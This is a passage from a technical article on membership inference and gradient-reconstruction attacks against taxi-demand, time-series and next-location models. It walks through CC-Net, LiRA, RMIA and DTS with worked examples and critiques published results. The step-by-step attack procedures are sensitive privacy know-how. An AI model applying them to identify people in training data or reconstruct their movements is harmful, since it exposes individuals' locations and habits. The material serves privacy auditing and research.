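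Even then, the test is weak unless the model overfits badly. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread of $s$ on members and a larger spread $S$ on non-members. The best threshold is the error at which the two curves cross:

$$\tau = S\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(S/s)}{(S/s)^2-1}}$$

If the spread of the errors is 1 trip for members and 1.25 for non-members, the threshold is 1.11 trips. The test then flags 73% of members and 63% of non-members, and is right 55% of the time. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because errors near zero are only 1.25 times as likely for members as for non-members, so only 56% of the records that the model forecasts almost exactly are members.

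### Choosing a threshold without a list of members

Developers who test their own model know which records are members, so they can choose the threshold on half of the records and measure its accuracy on the other half. Using the same records for both overstates the accuracy. With 50 members, 50 non-members and a signal that is pure noise, the best threshold for those records is right about 56% of the time on average, rather than 50%.

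An outsider has no such list but can still control the false alarms. They can query the model with records that can't have been in the training data, such as those from the weeks after the firm released the model, and set the threshold at the confidence that only 1% of these records exceed. This works if the later records are as easy to forecast as non-members from the training months. If travel habits have changed, the model will usually be less confident about the later records, so the threshold will be too low and more than 1% of non-members from the training months will exceed it.

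If the firm has published its average training error, the outsider can flag a record as training data whenever the model's error on it is below that average. They can also train an imitation of the model on their own data and use the error threshold that works best on the imitation.

Some researchers assume the attacker already knows whether some of the records were in the training data. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies models that classify the points in a network. Its attacker knew the true membership of 10% to 80% of the points and trained a classifier on each point's probabilities and loss. This is a reasonable way to study what causes the leak, but a customer of a taxi firm would rarely know so much.

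Threshold tests often fail when the model's outputs on members and non-members are too similar, as Johansson and colleagues note. No choice of threshold fixes this. Demand models are prone to such similar outputs because most squares are empty most of the time and the correct forecast for them is obvious.

### The CC-Net experiment

Ozeki and colleagues ran the confidence test on CC-Net, the forecaster they built at Osaka University for five Japanese taxi firms. Their test is the most detailed published membership test on a taxi-demand model. A version titled *Privacy Preserved Taxi Demand Prediction System for Distributed Data* appeared at a geographic computing conference in November 2024.

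The data covered about 17,000 trips from five firms, grouped into cells of about 1 km and one-hour slots. One firm supplied 14 months of data and the other four supplied five months each. The firms held between 1,600 and 6,700 records each. The smallest set averaged roughly eleven records a day across about 980 square kilometres, so many of its counts must come from one or two passengers. The model had 760,000 parameters, more than 100 per record even for the firm with the most records, so it had plenty of capacity to memorise the data.

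CC-Net trains in four stages:

1. Each firm trains a feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an area and its recent counts into a list of numbers. For every record, the software makes two altered copies by cropping the series and adding noise. Training rewards the extractor for giving the two copies similar numbers and for giving copies of different records dissimilar ones. This is contrastive learning, and it doesn't use the demand levels.
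2. For ten rounds, each firm sends its parameters to a server, which compares the directions in which training is moving them.
3. Firms with similar directions form a cluster and exchange parameters with each other for 30 rounds. Each firm averages what it receives with its own parameters and trains further.
4. Each firm adds a small classifier and trains it on its own demand levels. This produces the three probabilities.

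The team expected this design to resist membership inference because learning from several firms should keep a model from overfitting to one firm's records. That is plausible for the feature extractor, but in the last stage the classifier learns from one firm's records alone.

They compared CC-Net with a model trained on raw data and with four existing ways to protect passengers:

| Method | How it protects | What the team wrote about the attack |
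|---|---|---|
| Geomasking | Adds Gaussian noise to the places and times in each trajectory | No separate result |
| CNoise | Adds Laplace noise to locations, for differential privacy | Same level of protection as CC-Net |
| LSTM-trajGAN | Replaces real trajectories with synthetic ones from a neural network | No separate result |
| DP-FedAvg | Adds noise to the joint model's parameters when the server averages them | Strong defence |

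CC-Net forecast demand with higher balanced accuracy than all four. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each demand level, so the many quiet hours don't dominate. DP-FedAvg did worse than a model that a firm trained alone, which defeats the purpose of training together.

CNoise loses accuracy because it moves pick-ups so far. It draws noise with a scale of $2\sqrt{2}\,S/\epsilon$, where $S$ measures how far apart the locations can be. With $S$ at 1 km and epsilon at 1, a pick-up typically moves 2.8 km, nearly three cells away. The team did not state the epsilon they used, so it's hard to know how much protection CC-Net's match with CNoise implies. CNoise would protect hardly anyone if epsilon were large, but with a small epsilon it would come with a guarantee against every attack, and CC-Net would have matched it only on the attack tested.

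### What "40.4% better" can mean

The team's headline result is that CC-Net has a "40.4% better success rate" against the attack than the model trained on raw data. They show the success rates themselves only as bars in a chart, and don't define success. The phrase has at least three readings. If half of the tested records were members, and the attack on CC-Net did no worse than guessing, each reading implies a minimum accuracy for the attack on the raw-data model:

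| Reading | Attack's accuracy on the raw-data model |
|---|---|
| The attack's accuracy fell by 40.4 percentage points | at least 90.4% |
| The attack's accuracy fell by 40.4% of its earlier value | at least 83.9% |
| The share of failed guesses rose by 40.4% of its earlier value | at least 64.4% |

The first two would be remarkable for such a simple attack on a model with three outputs. The third is more believable and fits how the group reported an earlier system. In *Balancing Privacy and Utility of Spatio-Temporal Data for Taxi-Demand Prediction* (2023), the same researchers trained a forecaster on synthetic trajectories made from six months of one large firm's data. They wrote that it defended against 60% of state-of-the-art attacks on the prediction model, with a 2.9% loss in performance. That phrasing is ambiguous too. If it meant that 60% of guesses were wrong when members and non-members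 were equal in number, an attacker could reverse every guess and be right 60% of the time.

"Success" could also mean the share of members that the attack flags, in which case the improvement may not be real. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.85, the attack flags 80% of members and 60% of non-members on the raw-data model, but 48% and 28% on CC-Net. The share of members flagged has fallen by 40%, but the attack still separates the two groups by 20 points. CC-Net is only less confident in general, and an attacker would respond by lowering the threshold.

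Ozeki and colleagues don't report the threshold, the number of members and non-members, or the false positive rate. The 40.4% is evidence that their design weakened this attack, but it doesn't show that a different threshold or a better attack would fail.

### Whether the result protects passengers

The team say the result shows that CC-Net protects passengers' spatio-temporal information. But each query concerned a cell and an hour, not a person. To link cells and hours to people, they cite an attack on aggregated location data, which used tables of counts and involved no forecasting model.

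The attacker must also supply the model's inputs, which include the firm's own recent demand in that area. An outsider rarely has those counts. Someone who has them already holds much of the training table, and the counts can reveal more about a passenger than the model can. If the firm's interface fills in the recent counts, the attacker can ask only about the coming hour, not a past Tuesday.

A test aimed at a passenger would have to be different. Suppose a commuter is the only person to call a taxi in her home square at seven. In the record for eight o'clock, the latest count is one if the firm included her ride and zero if it didn't. An attacker who knew the rest of the history could query both versions and see which one gets the higher confidence. The result would at least depend on her ride, though a neighbour's ride would have the same effect. Ozeki and colleagues didn't try this.

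They also ran only one kind of attack, about the weakest available. It doesn't use the actual demand level or adjust for how easy a record is to forecast.

### What the server and the partner firms receive

The attacker in the CC-Net experiment can't see the model's parameters, but the server and the other taxi firms can, because the design depends on sending those parameters.

This arrangement comes from the team's earlier 2023 system, which Goto and colleagues built with 16 firms. The researchers ran no attack on it and based their privacy claim on trip data never leaving the firms. They reported that the joint model scored 0.096 lower than the pooled model in accuracy and 0.310 lower in balanced accuracy. They summarized the loss as under 1%, which is consistent with these figures only if both are percentage points.

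Training could run for up to 300 rounds, so the server could collect as many as 4,800 individual models. The 16 firms split 10,327 usable events and used 64% of them for training, so each firm trained its models on only about 410 events. In the experiment the server also held the test data, a fifth of the total, which a curious operator could have used as known non-members to set a threshold.

In CC-Net's third stage, each firm receives the individual parameters of every firm in its cluster, not just an average, so competitors get access that normally only the server has. The similarity score used for clustering runs from −1 to 1, and accuracy was best with a threshold of −0.5, which excludes only firms whose parameters are moving in largely opposite directions. Most of the five firms therefore probably received most of the others' parameters.

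The firms seem to share only the feature extractor and keep the classifier, which rules out the confidence test. But a partner could still test the extractor. Contrastive training pushes the extractor to produce similar numbers for two altered copies of the same training record, so the partner could make two such copies of a candidate record and check whether the extractor's outputs for them are unusually similar.

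Direct exchange between firms also makes collusion a concern. *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which ten participants trained an image classifier without a central server. Membership attacks became more successful as more participants colluded, because fewer honest ones remained to hide each other's data. Five taxi firms are too few to provide much of this protection.

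### Reading demand from an update

Whoever receives an update can sometimes go beyond membership and reconstruct the data. Consider the final layer of a model that outputs three demand levels, trained on one record by plain gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the constant term for level $k$ is

$$g_k = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for that level and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct level and 0 for the others. With probabilities of 0.10, 0.71 and 0.19 and a correct level of "mid", the gradient is 0.10, −0.29 and 0.19. Only the correct level is negative, so the server can read it off.

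For a batch of records, the server sees the average gradient for each demand level, which is the model's mean probability for that level minus the share of records at that level. If the model gives "high" a mean probability of 0.20 and the gradient is 0.08, then 12% of the firm's records had high demand. The server learns nothing about individual passengers from this, but the figure would be useful to a competitor. *Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version of the attack for federated graph neural networks, which learn from data arranged as linked points. It inferred each participant's mix of labels from its gradients, and existing defences barely helped unless they severely degraded the model.

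In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the data series. Their attacker is a server that follows the rules but studies what it receives. It starts with an invented history and future, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the real one. The search also favours series that repeat daily and follow a smooth trend, as real demand does.

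They tested the attack on three electricity datasets and one air quality dataset, scoring each reconstruction from 0 (perfect) to 2. When an update came from a single training example, the attack rebuilt the series almost exactly for a simple fully connected network, with an error below 0.00001. Reconstruction was harder for a temporal convolutional network, which has a more complicated structure. Without the extra assumptions about daily patterns, the error in reconstructing the history in one electricity dataset rose from 0.08 with one example to 0.47 with two and 0.55 with four. Adding those assumptions reduced the four-example error to about 0.12.

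Discarding part of the gradient hardly protected the simple network. Adding Gaussian noise raised this attack's error to 0.59, but an older attack that learns from noisy gradients still had an error of only 0.22. A fully recurrent network, which compresses the series step by step, hid the details but not the general trend.

Taxi firms are better protected than these examples suggest. CC-Net's default batch has 128 records, and *Hear No Evil* (2025) notes that large batches make reconstruction much harder because the gradients blur together. It argues that a simple check for malicious servers is enough to make the threat manageable. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, found that the attacks depend heavily on the model and that simple processing of the gradients can stop them. But making several passes over the data before each update doesn't guarantee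 safety. In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022), an attack designed for that situation recovered more than half of a participant's images in some settings, compared with 10% for earlier methods.

An attack on a federated demand model would at best recover the firm's counts. But for federated models trained on individuals' movements, *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) and its follow-up, *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (2024), describe attacks that recover the locations themselves.

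### Traffic forecasters in 2025 and 2026

No membership test on a traffic or demand forecaster seems to have appeared as a preprint in 2025 or 2026, although a transport journal may have published one. The closest is an attack that Orozco, Luo and Wahlström (2026) describe in their paper on *FedeRICo*, a federated system for forecasting road traffic. Each participant runs the sensors in one part of a city. Neighbours send each other short encoded messages about unusual traffic near their shared border, so that the forecast for one side can take account of a jam on the other.

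The researchers tested whether a dishonest neighbour could decode these messages. They split the 207 road sensors of a Los Angeles dataset among 12 participants. The attacker trained on messages for which it had the original traffic readings, then tried to reconstruct the readings from incoming messages. Its average error was 25.2 with the messages, against 15.8 for a version that used only the time and the position of the sensors. Both did worse than always guessing the average reading.

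The attack failed, but the attacker was a single small network. Its guesses correlated slightly better with the true readings when it used the messages (0.20 against 0.08), which leaves open whether a better attacker could extract something. Orozco and colleagues did not test the gradient summaries that each participant sends to the server every round. Road speeds are also less personal than taxi rides.

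A participant in a federation could also trace a record to its owner. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) describes a participant in a federated graph network who reconstructs data from intercepted gradients, then matches it to other participants using the typical pattern of each class in their data. Among taxi firms, a similar attack would reveal which company served a given hexagon at a given hour. The attack hasn't been demonstrated on forecasts.

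Membership tests would also be useful for checking deletion. In *Spatio-Temporal Graph Unlearning*, Guo, Sun and Wang (2025) built a forecaster that can remove the influence of chosen points in a network, such as the phones of users who withdraw consent. It divides the network into parts and retrains only those that contain the deleted points. On four datasets, including Californian road traffic and daily population movements, its error stayed within 1% to 2% of the error of a model retrained from scratch. They argue from the design that no influence remains, and the measures they list cover accuracy and computational efficiency. Running a membership test on the deleted points before and after deletion would check that argument directly.

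## A stronger test: comparing a forecaster with reference models

The confidence test flagged the empty suburb at four in the morning because almost any model would forecast that square correctly. To avoid this mistake, a tester needs to know how well a model forecasts a record it hasn't trained on. The tester therefore trains dozens of imitations of the target model, called reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target resembles.

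### Why one threshold doesn't suit every record

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of the same pictures and compared each picture's loss across the models. Some pictures had a low loss whether or not a model had trained on them, while the loss of others depended heavily on whether they were in the training data. Using a single threshold for every picture treats these losses as if they were on the same scale.

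Demand records vary just as much in how hard they are to predict. Dividing each error by the square root of the forecast corrects for the difference between busy and quiet grid squares, but not for unusual events such as a concert night at the stadium.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, adjusts for the difficulty of each record separately. Against a model that forecasts demand levels, it works like this:

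1. The tester trains, say, 64 reference models with the target's architecture and training procedure. Each one trains on a random half of the available records, so about 32 models have trained on any given record.
2. The tester queries every reference model with the record under test and notes the probability $p$ of the level that actually occurred.
3. The tester converts each probability to log-odds, $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities bunch up near 1, while log-odds roughly follow a bell curve.
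4. The tester computes the mean and standard deviation of $\phi$ for the models trained with the record ($\mu_{in}$, $\sigma_{in}$) and for those trained without it ($\mu_{out}$, $\sigma_{out}$).
5. The tester computes $\phi$ for the target model and compares how likely that value is under the two bell curves:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{in},\sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{out},\sigma_{out}^2)}$$

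A ratio above 1 favours membership, and the tester answers "member" when the ratio passes a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can detect more members at a given false positive rate than the likelihood ratio test if the tester knows both distributions exactly. LiRA only approximates the distributions, because it reduces each model to one number and assumes those numbers follow a bell curve.

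Here are two records that the confidence test got wrong, the suburb (a non-member) and the harbour (a member), with invented results from reference models:

| | Suburb, Monday 04:00 | Harbour, Saturday 02:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability for the actual level | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Target's log-odds | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| Models trained without the record: mean, spread | 3.9, 0.4 | −1.4, 0.6 |
| Models trained with the record: mean, spread | 4.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
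| Likelihood ratio | 0.87 | about 140 |

The target is very confident about the suburb, but all the reference models are too, so its confidence is no evidence of membership. For the harbour, the target gives the correct level a probability of 0.62. Reference models give that level about 0.20 when they haven't trained on that night and about 0.60 when they have, so the target almost certainly trained on it.

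This is the online version of LiRA. It needs reference models trained on the record under test, so the tester has to train new models for each new record. The offline version uses only models trained without the record, so the tester can prepare them once. It computes the chance that such a model would reach the target's log-odds or higher, which is 0.08% for the harbour and 51% for the suburb. The tester flags a record when this chance is below the false positive rate they will accept.

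Both versions depend on an accurate estimate of the spread from a few dozen models. With 32 models, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13%. For the harbour, an error of that size can put the chance from the offline version anywhere between 0.02% and 0.26%. Testers with fewer than 64 models therefore often use one shared spread for all records, which is less precise but more stable.

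Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found further weaknesses in LiRA, even with 256 reference models. They attacked image and shopping classifiers trained with standard measures against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. These measures made LiRA much weaker without reducing the classifiers' accuracy. When the tester set the threshold from reference models instead of the target's own labelled data, the actual false positive rate differed from the intended one. The records flagged at very low false positive rates also changed a lot between training runs, although the ranking of records was steadier. A taxi firm should therefore repeat the test on several training runs before concluding that particular records are exposed.

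### RMIA, which needs fewer models

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack called RMIA (robust membership inference attack) that can work with only one or two reference models. It compares the record under test, $x$, with many random records $z$ from the same population:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x,z)=\frac{\Pr(x\mid\theta)}{\Pr(x)}\Big/\frac{\Pr(z\mid\theta)}{\Pr(z)}$$

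Here $\Pr(x\mid\theta)$ is the target model's probability for the level that occurred, and $\Pr(x)$ is the average probability across reference models, half of them trained with the record and half without. RMIA's score is the share of random records for which this ratio is at least $\gamma$, which the tester usually sets to 1.

For the harbour, the reference average is 0.40, halfway between 0.20 and 0.60, so the target's probability is 1.55 times the average. If 995 of 1,000 random records have a smaller multiple, the harbour's score is 0.995. The suburb's multiple is about 1, which many non-members will match or exceed. When $\gamma$ is 1, the expected false positive rate is one minus the threshold, so a tester who flags scores above 0.99 should expect to flag about 1% of non-members.

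The offline version has no models trained on the record, so it estimates their effect:

$$\Pr(x)\approx \tfrac12\big((1+a)\Pr(x)_{out}+(1-a)\big)$$

With $a = 1/3$, the harbour's reference average is 0.47 instead of 0.40, and the multiple falls from 1.55 to 1.33. The formula assumes that training on the record would raise its probability to 0.73, but the probability measured with the online models was 0.60. Using the formula is somewhat less accurate, but it saves the tester from training new models for each record.

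On image classifiers, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's when each attack used a single reference model. Zarifzadeh and colleagues say RMIA beats LiRA with any number of reference models. But Jebreel and Sánchez cite later comparisons in which LiRA identified substantially more members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when the tester had more than 128 reference models.

### Signals for a model that forecasts numbers

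A model that forecasts the number of pick-ups gives no probability for the actual outcome, so the tester has to measure the distance between forecast and outcome instead. Suppose it forecasts 4, 5, 7 and 6 pick-ups for the next four hours, and the actual counts are 3, 5, 9 and 7:

| Signal | How the tester computes it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average of the squared errors | 1.5 |
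| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average size of the errors | 1.0 |
| Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) | Divide each error by the sum of forecast and actual count, then average | 0.086 |
| Trend | Fit a smooth curve to each series and measure the distance between the curves' coefficients | With straight lines, slopes of 0.8 and 1.6 per hour |
| Seasonality | Split each series into repeating cycles with a Fourier transform and measure the distance between the coefficients | 3.7 |
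| Learned embedding | Use a neural network (here one called TS2Vec) to turn each series into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists | Depends on the network |

To use LiRA, the tester replaces the log-odds with one of these signals and otherwise follows the same steps. RMIA needs a number between 0 and 1, so Johansson and colleagues converted each signal $s$ to $1/(1+s)$. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Models*, the master's thesis behind that work, Johansson and Olsson (2025) acknowledge that a better conversion may exist.

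SMAPE always lies between 0 and 1, which makes busy and quiet series comparable. But it works poorly for demand data, because when a square's actual count for an hour is zero, a good forecast of 0.01 and a terrible one of 5 both get a SMAPE of 1.

The seasonality signal adds little beyond the MSE. A Fourier transform keeps all the information in a series, so the distance between all the coefficients of the forecast and those of the actual series is nearly proportional to the square root of the MSE, with extra weight on a constant over- or underestimate.

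Johansson and colleagues also combined six signals in one attack, Multi-Signal LiRA. It multiplies their likelihood ratios as if the signals were independent, although they are correlated because all six measure the same forecast's distance from the same outcome. In earlier work on language models, modelling the correlations properly took more than 400 reference models, and the team trained 64.

### The first attacks on forecasters

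Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues (2024) introduced the trend and seasonality signals in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models*, which reports the first membership tests on models that forecast numerical series. They used recordings of brain activity (EEG) from 32 patients and heart activity (ECG) from 600. They trained six kinds of forecaster on 42.5% of the patients and kept another 42.5% as non-members.

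Their attack used no reference models. The tester already knew the status of 450 training windows and 450 others, trained many small classifiers on some of them and tested these on the rest. Adding trend and seasonality raised the AUC by between 3% and 26%, depending on the forecaster, compared with MSE alone. This is the share of members caught at a false positive rate of 1%, for forecasts of five steps:

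| Forecaster | Parameters | EEG, MSE | EEG, seasonality | ECG, MSE | ECG, seasonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 800 | 3% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| TCN | 1,000 | 23% | 42% | 1% | 2% |
| LSTM | 34,000 | 18% | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| NFT | 130,000 | 20% | 37% | 1% | 2% |
| TimesNet | 160,000 | 2% | 6% | 3% | 36% |
| PatchTST | 3 million | 7% | 63% | 34% | 99% |

A model's number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how much it leaks. On the brain data, the TCN (a small convolutional network) leaked far more than TimesNet, which has 160 times as many parameters, but on the heart data TimesNet leaked more.

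The high figures must come mostly from the forecasters, although the classifiers might have learned to recognise patients. The seasonality feature included the coefficients of the actual series, which don't depend on the forecaster, and windows from one patient could land in both the classifiers' training data and their test data. Brain signals are distinctive enough to identify people. But a classifier that recognised patients would have succeeded against every forecaster, and on the heart data the classifier caught only 2% or 3% of members for four of the six forecasters.

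Koren and colleagues left tests of whole patients to future work.

### A classifier in place of a formula

Johansson and colleagues worried that any hand-made signal throws away information. Their Deep Time Series attack, or DTS, trains a neural network on the raw forecasts and outcomes:

1. The tester trains reference models, as for LiRA.
2. For each reference model, the tester takes a random tenth of the windows and stores the forecast, the actual outcome and whether that model had trained on the window.
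3. The tester trains a classifier to predict that last item from the forecast and the outcome.
4. The tester gives the classifier the target model's forecast for the record, along with the actual outcome. The result, between 0 and 1, is the membership score.

With 64 reference models and 40 people under test, the classifier gets about 3.8 million labelled examples. Each person's data is in about half of the reference models, so the outcome alone can't reveal the label, and the classifier has to learn how training on a person's data changes the forecasts. In the online version it can learn this for the people under test, while in the offline version it has to generalise from other people.

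DTS needs more computing power and tuning than LiRA. Johansson and Olsson point out that it also has no obvious way to choose a threshold.

### From many windows to one person

To test whether a person's data was used, Johansson and colleagues multiply the scores of all that person's windows:

$$\text{score}_{\text{user}}=\prod_{(X,Y)}\text{score}(X,Y)$$

They considered a majority vote, the average and the median, and chose the product after some trials. In practice they add the logarithms, which gives the same ranking.

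Combining many weak signals can produce a strong one. Suppose a signal differs between members and non-members by a tenth of a standard deviation, which gives an AUC of 0.53 for a single window. If the windows are independent, combining them increases the gap in proportion to the square root of their number. The AUC would be 0.78 with 124 windows and practically 1 with 14,881.

Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, so a person's 14,881 windows contain only about 124 separate stretches of data. The product counts all 14,881 as separate evidence, which causes several problems.

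The score can't be interpreted as a probability. If every window gives a ratio of 1.05 in favour of membership, the product is about 420 over 124 windows and has more than 300 digits over 14,881 windows. The score may still rank people well, but a tester has to set the threshold using people whose membership status is known.

Overlapping windows also give unusual events too much weight. A single unusual hour appears in the outcomes of 20 consecutive windows and the inputs of 100 more, so it can outweigh the rest of the person's data.

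Unequal histories would be a particular problem for mobility data. DTS scores are below 1, so multiplying more of them gives a smaller product. A taxi customer with 80 trips would usually score lower than one with ten, whether or not either was in the training data. This didn't affect the experiments, because everyone had the same number of windows. Averaging the logarithms of the scores would avoid the problem.

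### The experiment on brain signals and electricity

Johansson and colleagues tested these attacks on 100 EEG patients and 100 Portuguese electricity customers. From each patient they took one minute of recording from three electrodes, at 250 readings a second. The electricity data covers 15,000 hours, or about 20 months. The team kept only customers whose average use was at least 50 kilowatts, about a hundred times that of an ordinary home. Most are presumably businesses or large buildings, though the paper calls them households.

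They trained two forecasters on data from 20 people at a time. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series step by step. The other was N-HiTS, a newer network that combines forecasts at several time scales and was more accurate on both datasets. Training stopped once the error on a separate group hadn't improved for three rounds. The attacker knew the model's architecture and training procedure and could query it, but couldn't see its parameters. They trained 64 reference models for each attack and repeated everything five times with newly drawn people.

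This table shows the best result out of 16 attack variants in each case. The first column of results is for single windows at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the other two are for whole people at a false positive rate of zero:

| Data and forecaster | Windows caught, online | People caught, online | People caught, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23% (DTS) | 100% (LiRA and RMIA) | 42% (RMIA) |
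| EEG, LSTM | 4% (Multi-Signal LiRA) | 41% (RMIA) | 19% (RMIA) |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 7% (DTS) | 73% (RMIA) | 13% (DTS) |
| Electricity, LSTM | 5% (DTS) | 38% (LiRA) | 9% (LiRA and DTS) |

An attack that detects few training windows can still detect most of the people whose data was used for training. Against N-HiTS on the brain data, LiRA with the learned embedding detected 7.41% of windows at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but it detected all the patients with no false positives in all five runs. On the electricity data, RMIA with the seasonality signal detected under 1% of windows but 73% of customers.

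These figures need some caution because the team could pick the best of 16 variants only after seeing the results, and a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which would work best. The 73% is an average of runs that varied by about 20 percentage points, and each run had only 20 non-members, so a false positive rate of zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. The data was also split by person, so if a window was in the training data, so were that person's other 14,880. A high score for a window may therefore show that the model learned the person's habits, not that it memorised that window.

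The paper's figures suggest that the models overfitted, or at least that they did much better on people in the training data, although the paper concludes that early stopping prevented overfitting. Relative to the size of the series, the forecasting error was between 25% and 61% higher on unseen people than on the training group. Jebreel and Sánchez propose the ratio of test loss to training loss, which takes little computation, as a warning sign because it tracked LiRA's success on their classifiers. It would have worked only partly here. The absolute error on the brain data was about 1.8 times as high on unseen people for both forecasters, yet LiRA identified every patient with N-HiTS and at most 35% with the LSTM.

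Koren and colleagues' earlier attack caught at most 15% of people and almost no windows in the same experiment, even though it was given the true membership of some of them. They had reported that it caught 44% of windows at a false positive rate of 1% for an LSTM on EEG data. Johansson and Olsson suspect that the earlier forecasters were badly fitted, since their errors were about 10 million times larger. But Koren and colleagues had rescaled their data, while the thesis gives errors in the original units, in which brain signals are tiny numbers, so the errors can't be compared. Johansson and Olsson acknowledge this possibility. A more likely cause of the attack's failure is that each of its classifiers was trained on only 50 windows.

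### The gap between online and offline

Online attacks, which can train reference models on the tested people, did far better than offline attacks, which can't. On the brain data with N-HiTS, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, DTS caught 15.8% of windows online and 0.7% offline, while LiRA caught 2.6% online and 0.1% offline. Offline LiRA was close to guessing, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.56 for the different signals. RMIA did better offline, with an AUC of up to 0.75.

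The team suggests that differences between people cause the gap, which is much wider than in studies of images. An offline tester uses models trained on 20 other patients to estimate how well a model would forecast a patient's signal without having trained on it. With so few patients, the estimate depends heavily on which 20 they are. A patient can look like a member merely because the target model's training group included someone similar.

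Both versions assume that the tester already has the records under test, and the online version also trains reference models on them. A firm auditing its own model has these records, so it should run the online version. An outsider who has 20 months of a customer's hourly electricity use would learn little more from a membership test than that the customer's data was used to train this particular model.

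The team also tested the attacks on N-HiTS using only some of the windows from each person's brain recording. The attacks stayed strong even with a small fraction of the windows, but the windows overlap so much that a random 5% of them (744 windows) still covers more than 99% of the minute of recording. The test therefore doesn't show what an attacker could do with only three seconds of recording.

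### Longer forecasts and more people

The team varied two other conditions, using N-HiTS on the electricity data. As the forecast horizon grew from 5 to 80 hours, the forecasts leaked more about single windows. At the customer level, DTS kept improving with longer horizons, while the LiRA attacks peaked at about 20 hours and then declined. The team ran each horizon only once, so small differences mean little.

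The attacks became less successful as the training group grew from 10 to 20 to 40 people, whether they targeted windows or people. Adding noise during training also weakened the attacks, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

### What carries over to mobility

The figures shouldn't be read as estimates for taxi models, partly because neither dataset is about travel. Johansson and Olsson list GPS traces and public transport use among the data still to be tested.

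A "user" in these experiments is a whole series. The nearest equivalent in a demand model is the series of counts for one map square, or all the counts of one taxi firm in a jointly trained model. A successful user-level test would therefore show that the training data included a certain map square, which is rarely confidential, or a certain firm, which might be confidential, but it would not single out a passenger.

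Most demand models also reveal less per query. Many forecast only the next hour, so MSE and MAE rank the records identically, and trend and seasonality can't be measured. Demand models are usually trained on far more series. A city with 100 squares has five times as many series as the forecasters in the main experiment were trained on, and leakage seemed to fall as the number of series grew.

The method itself carries over well, and a firm can adapt it to test passengers. Suppose it has 20,000 customers and wants to audit 1,000 of them:

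1. For each of 64 reference models, the firm takes all the trips of the other 19,000 customers and adds the trips of a random half of the 1,000.
2. It counts the trips again and trains the model on the new counts.
3. For each audited rider, it picks the squares and hours of her trips and notes the demand level that the counts show when she is included.
4. It queries all the models for those records and compares the log-odds of that level between the models trained with her trips and those trained without them.
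5. It does the same with the target model, which must also have trained on a random half of the 1,000, and computes the likelihood ratio.

Each rider is in the data of about 32 reference models, and the counts are only about 2.5% lower than in the full data. For the commuter who leaves her quiet suburb at seven, the models trained with her trips might give "low" a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05, so she would be easy to detect. If a neighbour outside the audited group takes a taxi at the same hour, both sets of models will forecast "low" and the gap will disappear. The commuter's evening trips change no label, so they add nothing to the score.

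An outsider couldn't run this test because it requires the firm's complete trip records. The offline results suggest that an outsider with similar data from other sources would do much worse. Competitors' data might differ from the firm's even more than one group of patients differs from another.

The user-level results apply more directly to next-location models, where each training sequence belongs to one person. Researchers have already run LiRA against such models.

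## Testing models that predict where a person goes next

A next-location model gives a probability to every place a person might visit next. Navigation apps use such models, as do services that recommend restaurants or shops.

Models that predict a person's next location are more exposed to membership inference than count forecasters because each training sequence belongs to one person. Suppose the commuter from the quiet suburb visits a clinic on Thursday afternoons. Her visit adds one drop-off to a busy square's count in a demand model's training data, but in a next-location model's data it is a step in her own sequence, between her office and her home, and training rewards the model for predicting it. The next-location model also chooses among thousands of places instead of three demand levels, which gives an attacker more information.

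Some next-location models also take a user ID as input. They store a short list of numbers for each user, trained only on that user's data. One of the models that Kouam and colleagues audited stores 40 numbers per user. A person outside the training data has no such list, so if the interface accepts someone's ID, the tester knows that the model trained on their data. The tester still has to find out which of that person's places and days went into training.

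### Testing for a visit to one place

In *Where Have You Been?*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built two membership tests for models that recommend the next venue to visit, such as a shop or café. Both adapt LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack.

Their location test asks whether the training data includes a visit by a given user to a given place. The attacker knows the user's ID and the place, but not when the visit happened or where the user was beforehand. The test therefore tries many possibilities:

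1. The attacker picks ten evenly spaced times of day and, for each time, ten random starting places.
2. For each combination, the attacker asks the model where this user would go next and notes the probability of the target place.
3. The attacker averages the ten probabilities for each time of day.
4. The attacker keeps the highest of the ten averages.
5. The attacker puts 128 reference models through the same queries, 64 trained with the visit and 64 without, and computes the likelihood ratio.

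Here is an invented example for one user and a clinic, with three starting places and three times:

| Starting place | 08:00 | 12:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Supermarket | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Park | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

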